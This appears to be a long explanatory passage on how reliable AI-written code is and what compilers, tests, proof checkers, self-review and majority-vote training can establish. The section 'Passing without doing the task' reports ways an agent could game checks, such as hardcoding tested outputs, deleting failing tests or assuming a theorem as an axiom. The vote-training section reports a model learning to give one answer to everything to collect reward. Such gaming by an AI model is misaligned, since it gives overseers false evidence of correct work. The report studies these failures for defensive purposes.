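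Yu and colleagues describe all the rejected patches as incorrect, but Wu, Feng and colleagues point out in a November 2026 audit, *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, that the rejections are only as reliable as the new tests. GPT-5 saw the developers' fix when it wrote the tests, so some may require a detail of that fix that the problem report didn't specify. Yu and colleagues manually checked all 500 tasks, found 53 with tests of this kind, and corrected them before counting the 2,184. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues note that it is the share of tasks that had bad tests, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

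Leaving out those 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, so a tenth of the tasks accounted for almost a quarter of the rejections, even after the corrections. Agents may make more mistakes on these tasks, or some of the corrected tests may still be too strict. If the passing patches were spread evenly across all the tasks, the rejection rate without these 53 would be about 17%.

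The share of patches found to be wrong also depends on how thorough the tests are. UTBoost, an earlier method that also used a model to write extra tests, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or 1%. The tests for harder problems can be just as weak. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent originally passed only 45.9%, the stronger tests lowered scores by 16.5 percentage points on average, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

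Tests that a model writes for itself are even less reliable. Wu and colleagues discuss an experiment with 449 tasks in which models wrote both the patches and the tests. Of the patches that passed these tests, 50 of 229 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (22%) and 58 of 176 from GPT-4o (33%) failed the benchmark's own tests. After the models revised their code in response to the tests they could see, Claude had 22 more passing patches, but only 8 more that were correct by the benchmark's standard. GPT-4o also gained 22 passing patches, of which 9 were correct.

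### Satisfying a maintainer

A project's maintainers decide which changes to accept, and they look for more than passing tests. In a study published in March 2026, four active maintainers judged 296 AI-written patches for 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The problems came from the projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

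The maintainers also judged 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, without being told which patches came from people. They approved only 68% of these. The study therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' approval rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores.

Before adjustment, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the problems on average, and the maintainers approved patches for about 21%. A patch that passed the tests therefore had a little under a 40% chance of approval, compared with 68% for a patch written by a person. From this gap, the study concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches, even after allowing for strict or inconsistent reviewers.

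The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. A common one was code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Other patches were rejected because they did not fix the problem or because they broke something else. Only these last two reasons make a patch functionally wrong, so the 24-point gap overstates how often the tests accepted code that did not work.

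The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Opus 4 failed fewer tests and produced more patches whose only fault was their quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

Maintainers' fussiness about small matters doesn't explain the whole gap. They also rated how close each patch was to being acceptable. If we count every patch that was at least 80% of the way there as a success, about 85% of the human patches succeed, but the models' adjusted scores are still only about half their test scores.

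The models had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and revise. The maintainers also could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The gap appeared to grow by about 10 percentage points a year, but this trend was uncertain. It shrank to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, when the analysis included only models that had been the best at their release.

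### Free of a known security flaw

Code can do everything its user asked for and still be open to attack. Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* presents a July 2026 study that tested four models on 200 tasks, each designed to expose one particular weakness. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Checkmarx, which sells software security tools, initiated and funded the study, but the independent researcher Ilya Kabanov controlled the tests and conclusions.

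The models produced working code 83 to 95% of the time, but Lagonsin reports that only 24 to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the weakness. Checkmarx gives the second range as a share of the working code instead. The difference is small because most of the code worked. For example, 36% of 95% is 34%.

In several cases, a model named the right defence in its planning notes and then wrote code without it. Telling the models to follow good security practice helped by only 1 to 8 percentage points on tasks set in real projects. Asking them to think harder did not make the code more secure, and it halved the number of working solutions. Having the model list possible attacks before writing anything worked better, raising the share of code that was both working and secure to 43–49%. Adding a security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%, but used four to five times as much computing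 as writing the code alone.

These figures don't measure how often ordinary AI-written code is insecure, because the tasks were chosen to invite a flaw. Some came from SusVibes, the benchmark in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which consists of 186 requests for features in real projects where human programmers had once introduced a vulnerability. An earlier model, Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 11.8% of the tasks both correctly and securely, and 79.3% of its solutions that passed the functional tests were insecure. Careful programmers might do much better, but the benchmark can't show that people in general make fewer of these mistakes, because it was built from mistakes people had made.

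Veracode's figures are higher and more recent, and come from prompts that did not mention security. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average security pass rate of 56% for the summer of 2026, with GPT-5.5 highest at 68%. In late October, Veracode (2026) announced that the average had risen to 62% and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol had set a record of 73%. The code therefore had a security flaw in 38% of tasks on average, and in 27% for the best models.

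The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, points out that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so part of the rise may come from adding stronger models to the list. He also could not reconcile the average with the more detailed results. The 18 models' scores do average 62%, but the pass rates for the four types of flaw average only 50%:

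| Type of flaw | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection (input that alters a database command) | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting (input that runs as code on a web page) | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection (input that forges entries in a log file) | 12% | 12.6% |

The four rates rose by only about one point on average, which is hard to reconcile with a six-point rise in the total. A different weighting might explain this, but Vonk found no published weights. The announcement compares the record 73% with a previous high of 68%, but Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier, so the best score has risen by only one point in a year.

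The differences between types of flaw are much larger than any of these changes. A standard function prevents most cross-site scripting, so a model can learn the safe pattern from examples, but to prevent log injection it has to trace user input through the program to a log. Models usually get two of these four problems right and the other two wrong, which a single pass rate of 62% doesn't show.

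### Likely code and correct code

If a model gave correct programs a higher probability than wrong ones, users could pick out the good code without running anything. Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tested this in December 2025 with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral, Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeLlama and OpenCoder. For each task, a model scored four programs, of which one was correct. The score was the average log-probability of the program's tokens,

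$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the task, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the program, and the average keeps longer programs from losing merely because they are longer.

One task was to add up the odd numbers in even positions in a list. CodeLlama gave a higher probability to a program that used the odd positions than to a correct one. Across 457 harder tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark, the most probable of four programs was correct about 5 to 6% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. On 151 tasks from HumanEval, the figure was 21 to 37%.

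Two features of the test may explain why the result was so far below chance. First, the correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution, while the three wrong ones were failed attempts by other language models. The tested models may have rated the wrong programs as more probable simply because they resembled code that models write. Second, the BigCodeBench tasks were ones that three stronger models had all failed, which selects for tasks where the natural-looking solution is wrong. The result therefore doesn't show that improbable code is usually better.

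There is still good reason to expect a weak relationship between a program's probability and its correctness. Nakkiran and colleagues found base models to be well calibrated after reducing each text to a short answer, but a program has no such short form. The same algorithm can appear with different variable names, comments and layout, and each version has its own probability, which depends as much on its style as on what it does.

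Ribeiro and Devanbu looked for a better signal inside the models. They recorded a model's internal activity as it read a correct program and then a wrong one for the same task, and subtracted one recording from the other. They repeated this for a number of tasks, found the direction in which the differences varied most, and used it to score new programs. These scores picked out the correct program 50 to 56% of the time on BigCodeBench.

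Part of that success may also come from distinguishing reference solutions from model-written code, since the examples used to find the direction included both. When the researchers instead used right and wrong programs written by a single Llama model, accuracy on BigCodeBench was only 12 to 33%. However, these examples covered just 20 tasks, and they gave 26 to 63% accuracy on HumanEval.

The researchers also had each model choose among several programs it had written, which removes the difference in authorship. On BigCodeBench, their best method raised the share of correct programs by 51% on average over a single attempt, but choosing at random raised it by 32.5%. The single attempts were evidently a low baseline, and the method's gain over a random choice was only about 14%. None of the existing ranking methods they tried did better than random there. The models seem to hold some information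 about correctness that their output probabilities don't reflect, though far too little to replace running the code. It is unknown whether this holds for much larger models.

### Why there is no single error rate

The main results below all give the share of code that failed.

| Standard | Models and date | Out of | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles (Veracode) | 11 models, summer 2026 | Code for 80 tasks | Nearly 0% |
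| Compiles (Chong and colleagues) | GPT-4o, Ministral3, Qwen3-Coder; April 2026 | 212 small changes to C projects | 1–15% |
| Passes the project's tests (Chong and colleagues) | The same three models | 98–143 changes that could be tested | 13–28% |
| Passes EvalPlus tests (Liu and colleagues) | GPT-4, 2023 | 145 programs that passed HumanEval | 14% |
| Passes all developer tests (Wang and colleagues) | Three agents, March 2025 | 877 patches that passed SWE-bench Verified | 7.8% |
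| Passes SWE-ABS tests (Yu and colleagues) | 30 agents, end of 2025 | 11,041 patches that passed SWE-bench Verified | 19.8% |
| Satisfies a maintainer | Five models up to September 2025 | 265 patches that passed SWE-bench Verified | About half, after adjustment; includes poor style |
| Works and avoids the target flaw (Lagonsin) | Four leading models, July 2026 | 200 tasks that invite a flaw | 64–76% |
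| Avoids four types of flaw (Vonk) | 18 models, October 2026 | Coding tasks in four languages | 38% |

Combining these rows into one overall figure would be a mistake. Some rates cover every answer, while others cover only code that had already passed some check, and the tasks range from a few lines to changes in large projects. Wu and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of patch correctness and chose not to pool the error rates for this reason.

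The same models can have very different success rates under standards that sound the same. eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 62% and GPT-5.5 at 68% on Veracode's security tests. In the study that Checkmarx funded, with figures published the same summer, each of these models produced working code without the target flaw at most 36% of the time.

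People also disagree about which programs are correct. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118 of them. Most of these rates also lack a human comparison. The exception is the maintainers' 68% approval rate for human patches. Compared with that rate, the models' result is still poor, but somewhat less so than it first looks.

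An error rate also counts every failure equally, whether a patch mishandles a password nobody would choose or exposes a company's customer database. And because it is an average, it is a poor guide to whether the next program a model writes will be correct. A model that passes 87% of cryptography tasks and 13% of log-injection tasks averages 50%, but someone who uses it for only one kind of task will almost never see a failure rate near 50%.

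## What compilers, tests and proof checkers can settle

Two of the models that Chong and colleagues tested called the same nonexistent function, so their agreement was not evidence that the code worked. A compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, would have reported the missing function within seconds.

### The feedback loop

A feedback environment is a setting in which someone can try out an attempt, and the result, not an opinion, shows whether it worked. A model uses one in a loop:

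1. Propose: the model writes an attempt, such as a program.
2. Run: a computer executes the attempt or applies some other mechanical check to it.
3. Compare: the computer compares the outcome with the required result.
4. Revise: if they differ, the model reads the outcome and writes a new attempt.

The loop ends when an attempt passes or the budget runs out. The required result has to come from outside the attempt, such as from a specification or an answer key. A pass or fail is enough to pick a good answer from a batch of samples, but revision works better with details, such as that the program returned 7 for an input when it should have returned 8.

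The loop is useful because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Finding two factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to confirm that they are factors.

### What each checker establishes

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the larger of two whole numbers, neither of them negative.

A type checker, which many compilers include, reads code without running it and confirms that every operation gets the kind of value it needs, such as a number rather than text. The result holds for every possible input, as long as the code doesn't bypass the checker. But the checker tests almost nothing about what a function does with those values, so a function meant to return the larger of two numbers still passes if it returns the smaller.

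A test suite runs a function on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with expected ones. Suppose the function should return the larger of two numbers, and the tests check that 2 and 5 give 5 and that 1 and 9 give 9. A function that always returns the second number passes both. Passing shows only that the function gave the expected output on the tested inputs. Two 64-bit numbers can form about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> pairs, so nobody can test them all. A failed test shows only that the function's output differs from the expected one, and either could be wrong.

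A proof checker, such as Lean, confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so it can establish a fact about all inputs at once. Suppose a function is meant to return the larger of two natural numbers, and someone proves that its result is always at least as large as both. That proof could be valid even if the function adds the numbers, because the statement doesn't require the result to be one of them. A proof checker can't determine whether the statement matches what its author meant, and it doesn't check anything the statement omits, such as how long the function takes to run.

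### Why a checker makes extra samples worth drawing

Suppose a model solves a certain problem on 5% of its attempts. The chance that 50 independent attempts include at least one correct answer is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} = 0.92$$

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 5% of the time, and we sample 50 answers. If the most common wrong answer has a probability of 30%, a majority vote would almost never choose the correct one, because the wrong answer would get about 15 votes and the correct answer two or three. A checker that accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones needs only one correct answer among the 50, and the chance of that is 92%.

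The calculation needs the success rate on the specific problem, because an average over many problems can badly overstate how much extra samples will help. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a small Llama model was right on 27% of its attempts at 128 competition mathematics problems. If that were its chance on every problem, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

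### How false passes limit the benefit

Most checkers accept some wrong answers. Suppose the model with a 5% success rate makes 1,000 attempts, of which 50 are right and 950 are wrong. If the checker accepts 2% of the wrong ones (19), 50 of the 69 accepted answers (72%) are correct. If it accepts 10% of them (95), only 50 of the 145 accepted answers (34%) are correct.

Iyengar gives a general formula. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt is right, $\tau$ the chance that the checker accepts a right one, and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt then passes with probability $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$. If the system makes $N$ independent attempts and submits a random one of those that pass, it submits a correct answer with probability

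$$\frac{\tau p}{s}\,\bigl(1-(1-s)^N\bigr)$$

The fraction is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and the bracket is the chance that anything passes at all. More attempts increase only the bracket. With $p = 0.05$ and a checker that accepts every right answer, the formula gives:

| Attempts | No false passes | 2% of wrong attempts pass | 10% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
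| 10 | 40% | 37% | 27% |
| 50 | 92% | 70% | 34% |
| 500 | Nearly 100% | 72% | 34% |

A pass from the same checker is much stronger evidence of correctness on easy problems than on hard ones, where the model most needs help. If the model were right half the time, 91% of the accepted answers would be correct even if 10% of the wrong ones passed.

Rejecting right answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones. If the checker accepts no wrong answers, the only effect is that the system needs more attempts. But if it accepts some, rejecting right answers makes the wrong ones a larger share of what it accepts. When 2% of wrong attempts pass, for example, rejecting half the right answers lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct from 72% to 57%.

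*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used short programming tests as the checker and found that, among programs that passed, those from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. Iyengar found a seemingly opposite pattern, in which the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

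Both can be true because they are shares of different things. Suppose a weak model is right on 10% of attempts and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right on 90% of attempts and 31% of its wrong programs pass. The strong model's errors are harder to catch, perhaps because they are nearly right, but they are so rare that only 3% of its passing programs are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's. Running the weak model until a program passes therefore gives a correct program at most 88% of the time, which is below the strong model's 90% on a single try. Stroebl and colleagues found that several real models could not match GPT-4o's single-try accuracy, however many attempts they were given.

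Extra attempts can even make the overall result worse if a faulty program does more harm than a working one does good. If the harm is four times the benefit, submitting a program is worthwhile only when it has more than an 80% chance of being right. In experiments with this ratio, Stroebl and colleagues found that four Llama models did best with at most five attempts per problem, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. The models solved the easy problems within a few tries. After that, most new passes were on hard problems, where a passing program was more likely to be wrong.

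Some systems use other models as checkers. Iyengar analyzed the verdicts of eight such judges on a Llama model's answers to competition mathematics problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of relying on one raised the acceptance rate for right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On graduate-level science questions, however, extra verdicts raised the success rate by up to 4.8 points. Judges that share errors have the same weakness as the correlated voters discussed earlier, so adding more of them may achieve little.

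### A model reviewing its own answer

A model can also look for mistakes by rereading its answer, without running anything or receiving new information. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this with the models of that year. They asked a model a question, told it to review its answer for problems, and then asked it to answer again using the review.

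GPT-4's accuracy on 200 grade-school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Huang and colleagues suggest that the request for a review made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose another option, since the wrong options often seemed relevant too.

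Earlier experiments had found large gains from self-review, but the review stopped as soon as the model's answer matched the answer key. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. Most of this gain could have come from the key alone. On these five-option questions, someone who guessed at random among the remaining options each time the key rejected an answer would go from 75.8% to about 88% in two rounds.

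Newer models do better, though unevenly. *SciΠvot* (2026) tested five models on decisions in scientific research projects, then let them reconsider. The models could read more of the project files but were not told whether they had been right. In the first review, they corrected 422 errors and introduced 302, which raised average accuracy from 39.2% to 44.0%. A second review lowered it to 42.3%.

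These numbers imply about 2,500 answers, of which roughly 980 were right at first and 1,520 wrong. The review made 31% of the right answers wrong and corrected 28% of the wrong ones. Accuracy rose only because more of the answers were wrong to begin with. At the same rates, a model that started at 60% would have dropped to about 53%. This also helps explain GPT-4's decline in 2023, because a model that is right 95.5% of the time has few errors to correct and many right answers that a review could make wrong.

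*SIRIS* (2026) tested whether models can identify when an error in a simulation matters. Self-review clearly improved GPT-5.6 Sol's choices, correcting 31 errors and adding 10. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it corrected 17 and added 15.

Models may find mistakes more easily when someone else seems to have made them. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an experiment by Tsui in which 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they were presented as outside text. The average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5%. *Cross-Context Review* therefore proposes reviewing an answer in a separate session. Developers can also train models to correct themselves, and *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) mentions SCoRe, which does this with reinforcement learning. Both approaches could help models fix more errors for each new one they introduce,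 but they don't supply facts that the model lacks.

### Tests that accept or reject the wrong things

A test suite can pass an incorrect program simply because it misses a case. In one task that Stroebl and colleagues examined, a program had to return only the positive numbers from a list. A model's program also converted decimals to whole numbers, which would turn 2.5 into 2. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

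Tests can also reject valid solutions by requiring details that the task never specified. Some of the tests that GPT-5 wrote for Yu and colleagues did this.

In 2026, OpenAI found both kinds of fault in SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts its recommendation.

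An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then inspected the code and ran tests for each of these, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they identified 249 (34.1%). The faults fell into four main groups:

- Some tests were too strict and required details that the task description did not mention.
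- Some descriptions left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- Some tests checked too little of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions could pass.
- Some descriptions were misleading and pointed towards behavior that the tests rejected.

Only the third fault makes scores too high, while the others mostly make them too low. We can't correct a model's score by subtracting 30% of the tasks, because a model can pass a broken task. Since 30% of the tasks are broken and the best model passed 80.3% of all tasks, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have submitted incomplete solutions that weak tests accepted, or guessed the unstated details correctly.

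The true share of broken tasks could be higher, since nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks as closely. Tests that check too little are probably the easiest fault to overlook, because a wrong solution that passes leaves no failure to investigate. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in only 4.1%.

### Tests written by the model that wrote the code

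Most programming requests don't come with tests, so a model often writes its own. Every test needs an input and an expected output, and errors are usually in the expected output. If a model writes a function that returns the smaller of two numbers instead of the larger, and then reads that function to write a test, it may put 2 as the expected output for 2 and 5.

In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) measured how often model-written tests catch faulty model-written programs. They collected the programs from five models, none of them a leading one. Depending on how they selected the tests, the test inputs made 32 to 39% of the programs give a wrong output. But the tests reported a failure for only about 1 to 2% of the programs, because the expected outputs were usually wrong too. Detection improved by about 6.6% on average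 when the models writing the tests saw only the task description and not the code.

These rates apply to unusually difficult faults. Hamidi and colleagues removed 59% of the faulty programs because almost any input exposed their errors, then kept only the hardest remaining fault for each task.

One way to get better expected outputs is to compute them with a different program. *CodeChemist* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for languages such as Lua, which models write less well than Python. The model writes ten Python solutions to the same problem, a computer runs them on a set of inputs, and the most common output for each input becomes the expected one. The method then picks the Lua program that matches the most expected outputs. For a small Qwen model, this raised the success rate in Lua from 34.1% to 57.8% on one benchmark. When the model wrote the expected outputs without running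 any Python, the rate was 49.7%.

The method fails when the Python solutions are wrong. According to the paper's failure analysis, this caused most of the incorrect tests, and when the Python was wrong, the same model's code in other languages also failed 78 to 97% of the time. The 97% figure is little evidence of shared errors, because it comes from a hard benchmark where the model's Lua code failed 97% of the time overall. On the easier benchmark, Lua code failed 91% of the time when the Python was wrong, compared with 66% overall, so the errors do overlap considerably. A model that misunderstands a problem will probably misunderstand it in both languages, and its wrong code will then pass the tests.

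Leading models also struggle to write reliable tests for large projects. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 coding agents write tests for 619 tasks, then ran the tests on 82,579 patches that the official tests had already graded. GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected 88.57% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. If half the patches were correct, filtering them with these tests would raise that share to roughly 81% but discard about half the correct patches.

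GPT-5.6-sol had the best result, writing tests that detected the original fault and judged every patch correctly on 9.21% of the tasks. This is a demanding standard, since the average task had about 134 patches, and the researchers had removed tasks that most agents found easy. In one task, users of the web server Caddy wanted to set several default addresses at once. The agent's test required an error message if the setting was empty, so it rejected a patch that the official tests accepted. It also did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests did. The task description had not specified the error message or the order, so it is hard to say that the official tests were right and the agent's were wrong.

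### Passing without doing the task

A program can also pass a test without doing the task. A sorting program tested on only three particular lists can store the three sorted lists and return the right one. An agent that can edit the whole project could delete a failing test or change its expected output. Developers can prevent much of this by keeping some tests hidden and grading with their own copy of the test files. These precautions matter more when a model trains against a checker because, as Stroebl and colleagues warn, the model may learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses.

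Proofs have similar loopholes. Someone could add the desired theorem as a new axiom, or prove an easier statement with the same name. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a tool called Comparator that closes both. It checks that the proof establishes exactly the statement fixed in advance and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. People still have to judge whether the statement is the right one.

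### A proof that overturned an expectation

The usual method of multiplying two matrices, which are tables of numbers, takes about $n^3$ multiplications when each has $n$ rows and $n$ columns. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes about $n^{2.81}$ operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power of $n$ that any method can reach or come arbitrarily close to. By 2024, researchers had shown that ω is at most about 2.371. It can't be below 2, because the product has $n^2$ entries to compute.

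Many researchers expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be exactly 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" in this, though he was skeptical because he saw no strong argument either way. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported that opinions came down to "a sense of how the world should be". A poll of experts would probably have favored 2, as would a vote among models trained on the experts' writing.

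In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Several mathematicians soon found their own proofs or extended the result. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained it with a concrete algorithm. None of this contradicted the experts' expectation, since an even faster method might still have existed. Ruling that out required a proof about every possible method, which no amount of running and testing algorithms could provide.

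OpenAI published that proof on November 24, and the exponent is exactly 9/4. For matrices with 10,000 rows, $n^{9/4}$ is ten times $n^2$. The proof supposes that some method has an exponent below 9/4. Such a method could repeatedly shrink a certain kind of network that tests whether the words in a list are all different. But another theorem sets a minimum size for these networks, and enough shrinking would take them below it, which is impossible.

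The paper is 111 pages long, but the statement that Lean checks is short and readable. It allows methods that add, subtract and multiply, counts each operation once, and states that the exponent is 9/4. It leaves out division, which the paper's theorem includes. This makes little difference to the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that removing division doesn't change it when the numbers come from an infinite system, such as the real numbers. The Lean statement also leaves out the paper's minimum number of multiplications and divisions for each size of matrix.

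OpenAI's collection also contains mathematics without formal proofs, and Maier gives more weight to the formalized results. In October, OpenAI withdrew three of the unformalized manuscripts after someone found a sign error. A proof checker would have rejected the step containing it.

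## Training a model on its own majority answer

A checker lets a model learn from its own attempts, but many questions have no answer key or test suite. Majority voting needs neither, so researchers have tried training models to agree with their own majority answers. The vote adds no outside information about which answers are correct, yet training on it often improves a model considerably. Sometimes it destroys the model's ability to answer at all.

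### How the method works

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the questions of a test without seeing their answers. For each question, the procedure is:

1. Draw 64 samples from the current model.
2. Take the majority answer as the pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as correct although nobody has checked it.
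3. Pick 32 of the samples at random, and give each a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Adjust the model so that the rewarded samples become more likely and the others less likely.

The updated model then draws new samples and votes again, so the pseudo-labels can change as training goes on.

The adjustment in the fourth step depends on how each reward compares with the others for the same question. If $r_i$ is the reward of sample $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question, the sample's advantage is

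$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes samples with a positive advantage more likely and samples with a negative one less likely.

Suppose that 8 of 16 samples give the same wrong answer, 5 give the correct one, and the other 3 give three different wrong answers. The popular wrong answer becomes the pseudo-label, so the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each sample with the popular wrong answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each correct sample gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. An answer key would have pushed the other way:

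| Samples | Advantage with the majority answer as label | Advantage with the true answer as label |
|---|---|---|
| 8 with the popular wrong answer | +1 | −0.67 |
| 5 with the correct answer | −1 | +1.48 |
| 3 with other wrong answers | −1 | −0.67 |

If the model were trained only on this question, the next vote would probably be more lopsided, and the correct answer might eventually disappear from the samples.

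Zuo and colleagues nevertheless found large gains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but its score on the science questions of GPQA fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. After training on a mathematics test, the model's single answers were more accurate than its majority vote had been before training, so it had done more than learn to repeat its original majority answers. Training on one test also raised its scores on others.

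The paper attributes the success on AIME partly to "lucky hits", where a reward is right even though the majority answer is wrong. Early in training, the majority answer was right on only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were right. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the majority answer and so correctly received a reward of 0.

The 92% makes the rewards sound more informative than they were. The model got only about 13% of its attempts right at first, so giving every sample a reward of 0 would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. Also, whenever the pseudo-label is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer.

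### Two sources of wrong labels

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces wrong labels to two sources. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, or sampling noise may make the majority vote in a batch of samples differ from that answer.

They work this out for questions with two possible answers. Let $B$ be 1 if the modal answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $V$ be the chance that the vote differs from the modal answer. The chance that the label is wrong is then

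$$U = B + (1-2B)V$$

Let $V$ be the probability that sampling noise makes the majority answer differ from the modal answer, which is the one the model is most likely to give. If the modal answer is right, the majority label is wrong with probability $V$. If the modal answer is wrong, the label is wrong with probability $1-V$, since only sampling noise can produce a right one. $V$ shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows, so extra samples remove the noise but don't correct wrong modal answers.

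The 8-to-5 vote in the earlier example could have either cause. More samples would settle which answer is the most common, but someone without an answer key still wouldn't know whether to reward it.

### How training on votes collapses

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, using the model's own majority answers as pseudo-labels, which were almost never right. During training, the share of samples that agreed with the majority rose towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero.

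Before training, this model was right on only 0.8% of its attempts, or about 8 out of 960, so its accuracy could not fall much. The run is therefore good evidence that agreement can grow without correctness, but weak evidence that the method ruins capable models. In the same paper's tests of five models on six benchmarks, majority-vote training raised accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations, lowered it in 4 and collapsed in 3. None of the failures involved the largest model, which had 7 billion parameters, or the one that specialized in mathematics.

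A more capable model collapsed in an earlier experiment. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of mathematics problems and tested it on other problems. With each collection, training on majority answers roughly doubled the model's accuracy at its peak, and with two of them the peak matched that of training on true answers.

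The third collection, DAPO, has about 17,400 mostly difficult problems. When the model trained on its own majority answers to these problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply, while training on true answers kept improving it. The model's average reward jumped just as its accuracy fell. It had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

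The reward favors giving the same answer to every question. If every sample for every question ends in "7", every sample matches the majority and earns a reward of 1. A model can learn to do this without solving any problems, and on hard problems this may be easier to learn than the mathematics.

Accuracy did not collapse when Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on just the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They suggest this was because the model soon settled on one answer for each problem. Once all the samples for a problem agree, every advantage is zero and the problem no longer changes the model. A large collection keeps supplying problems on which the samples still disagree, so training keeps pushing the model towards agreement.

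### Why wrong labels often do little harm

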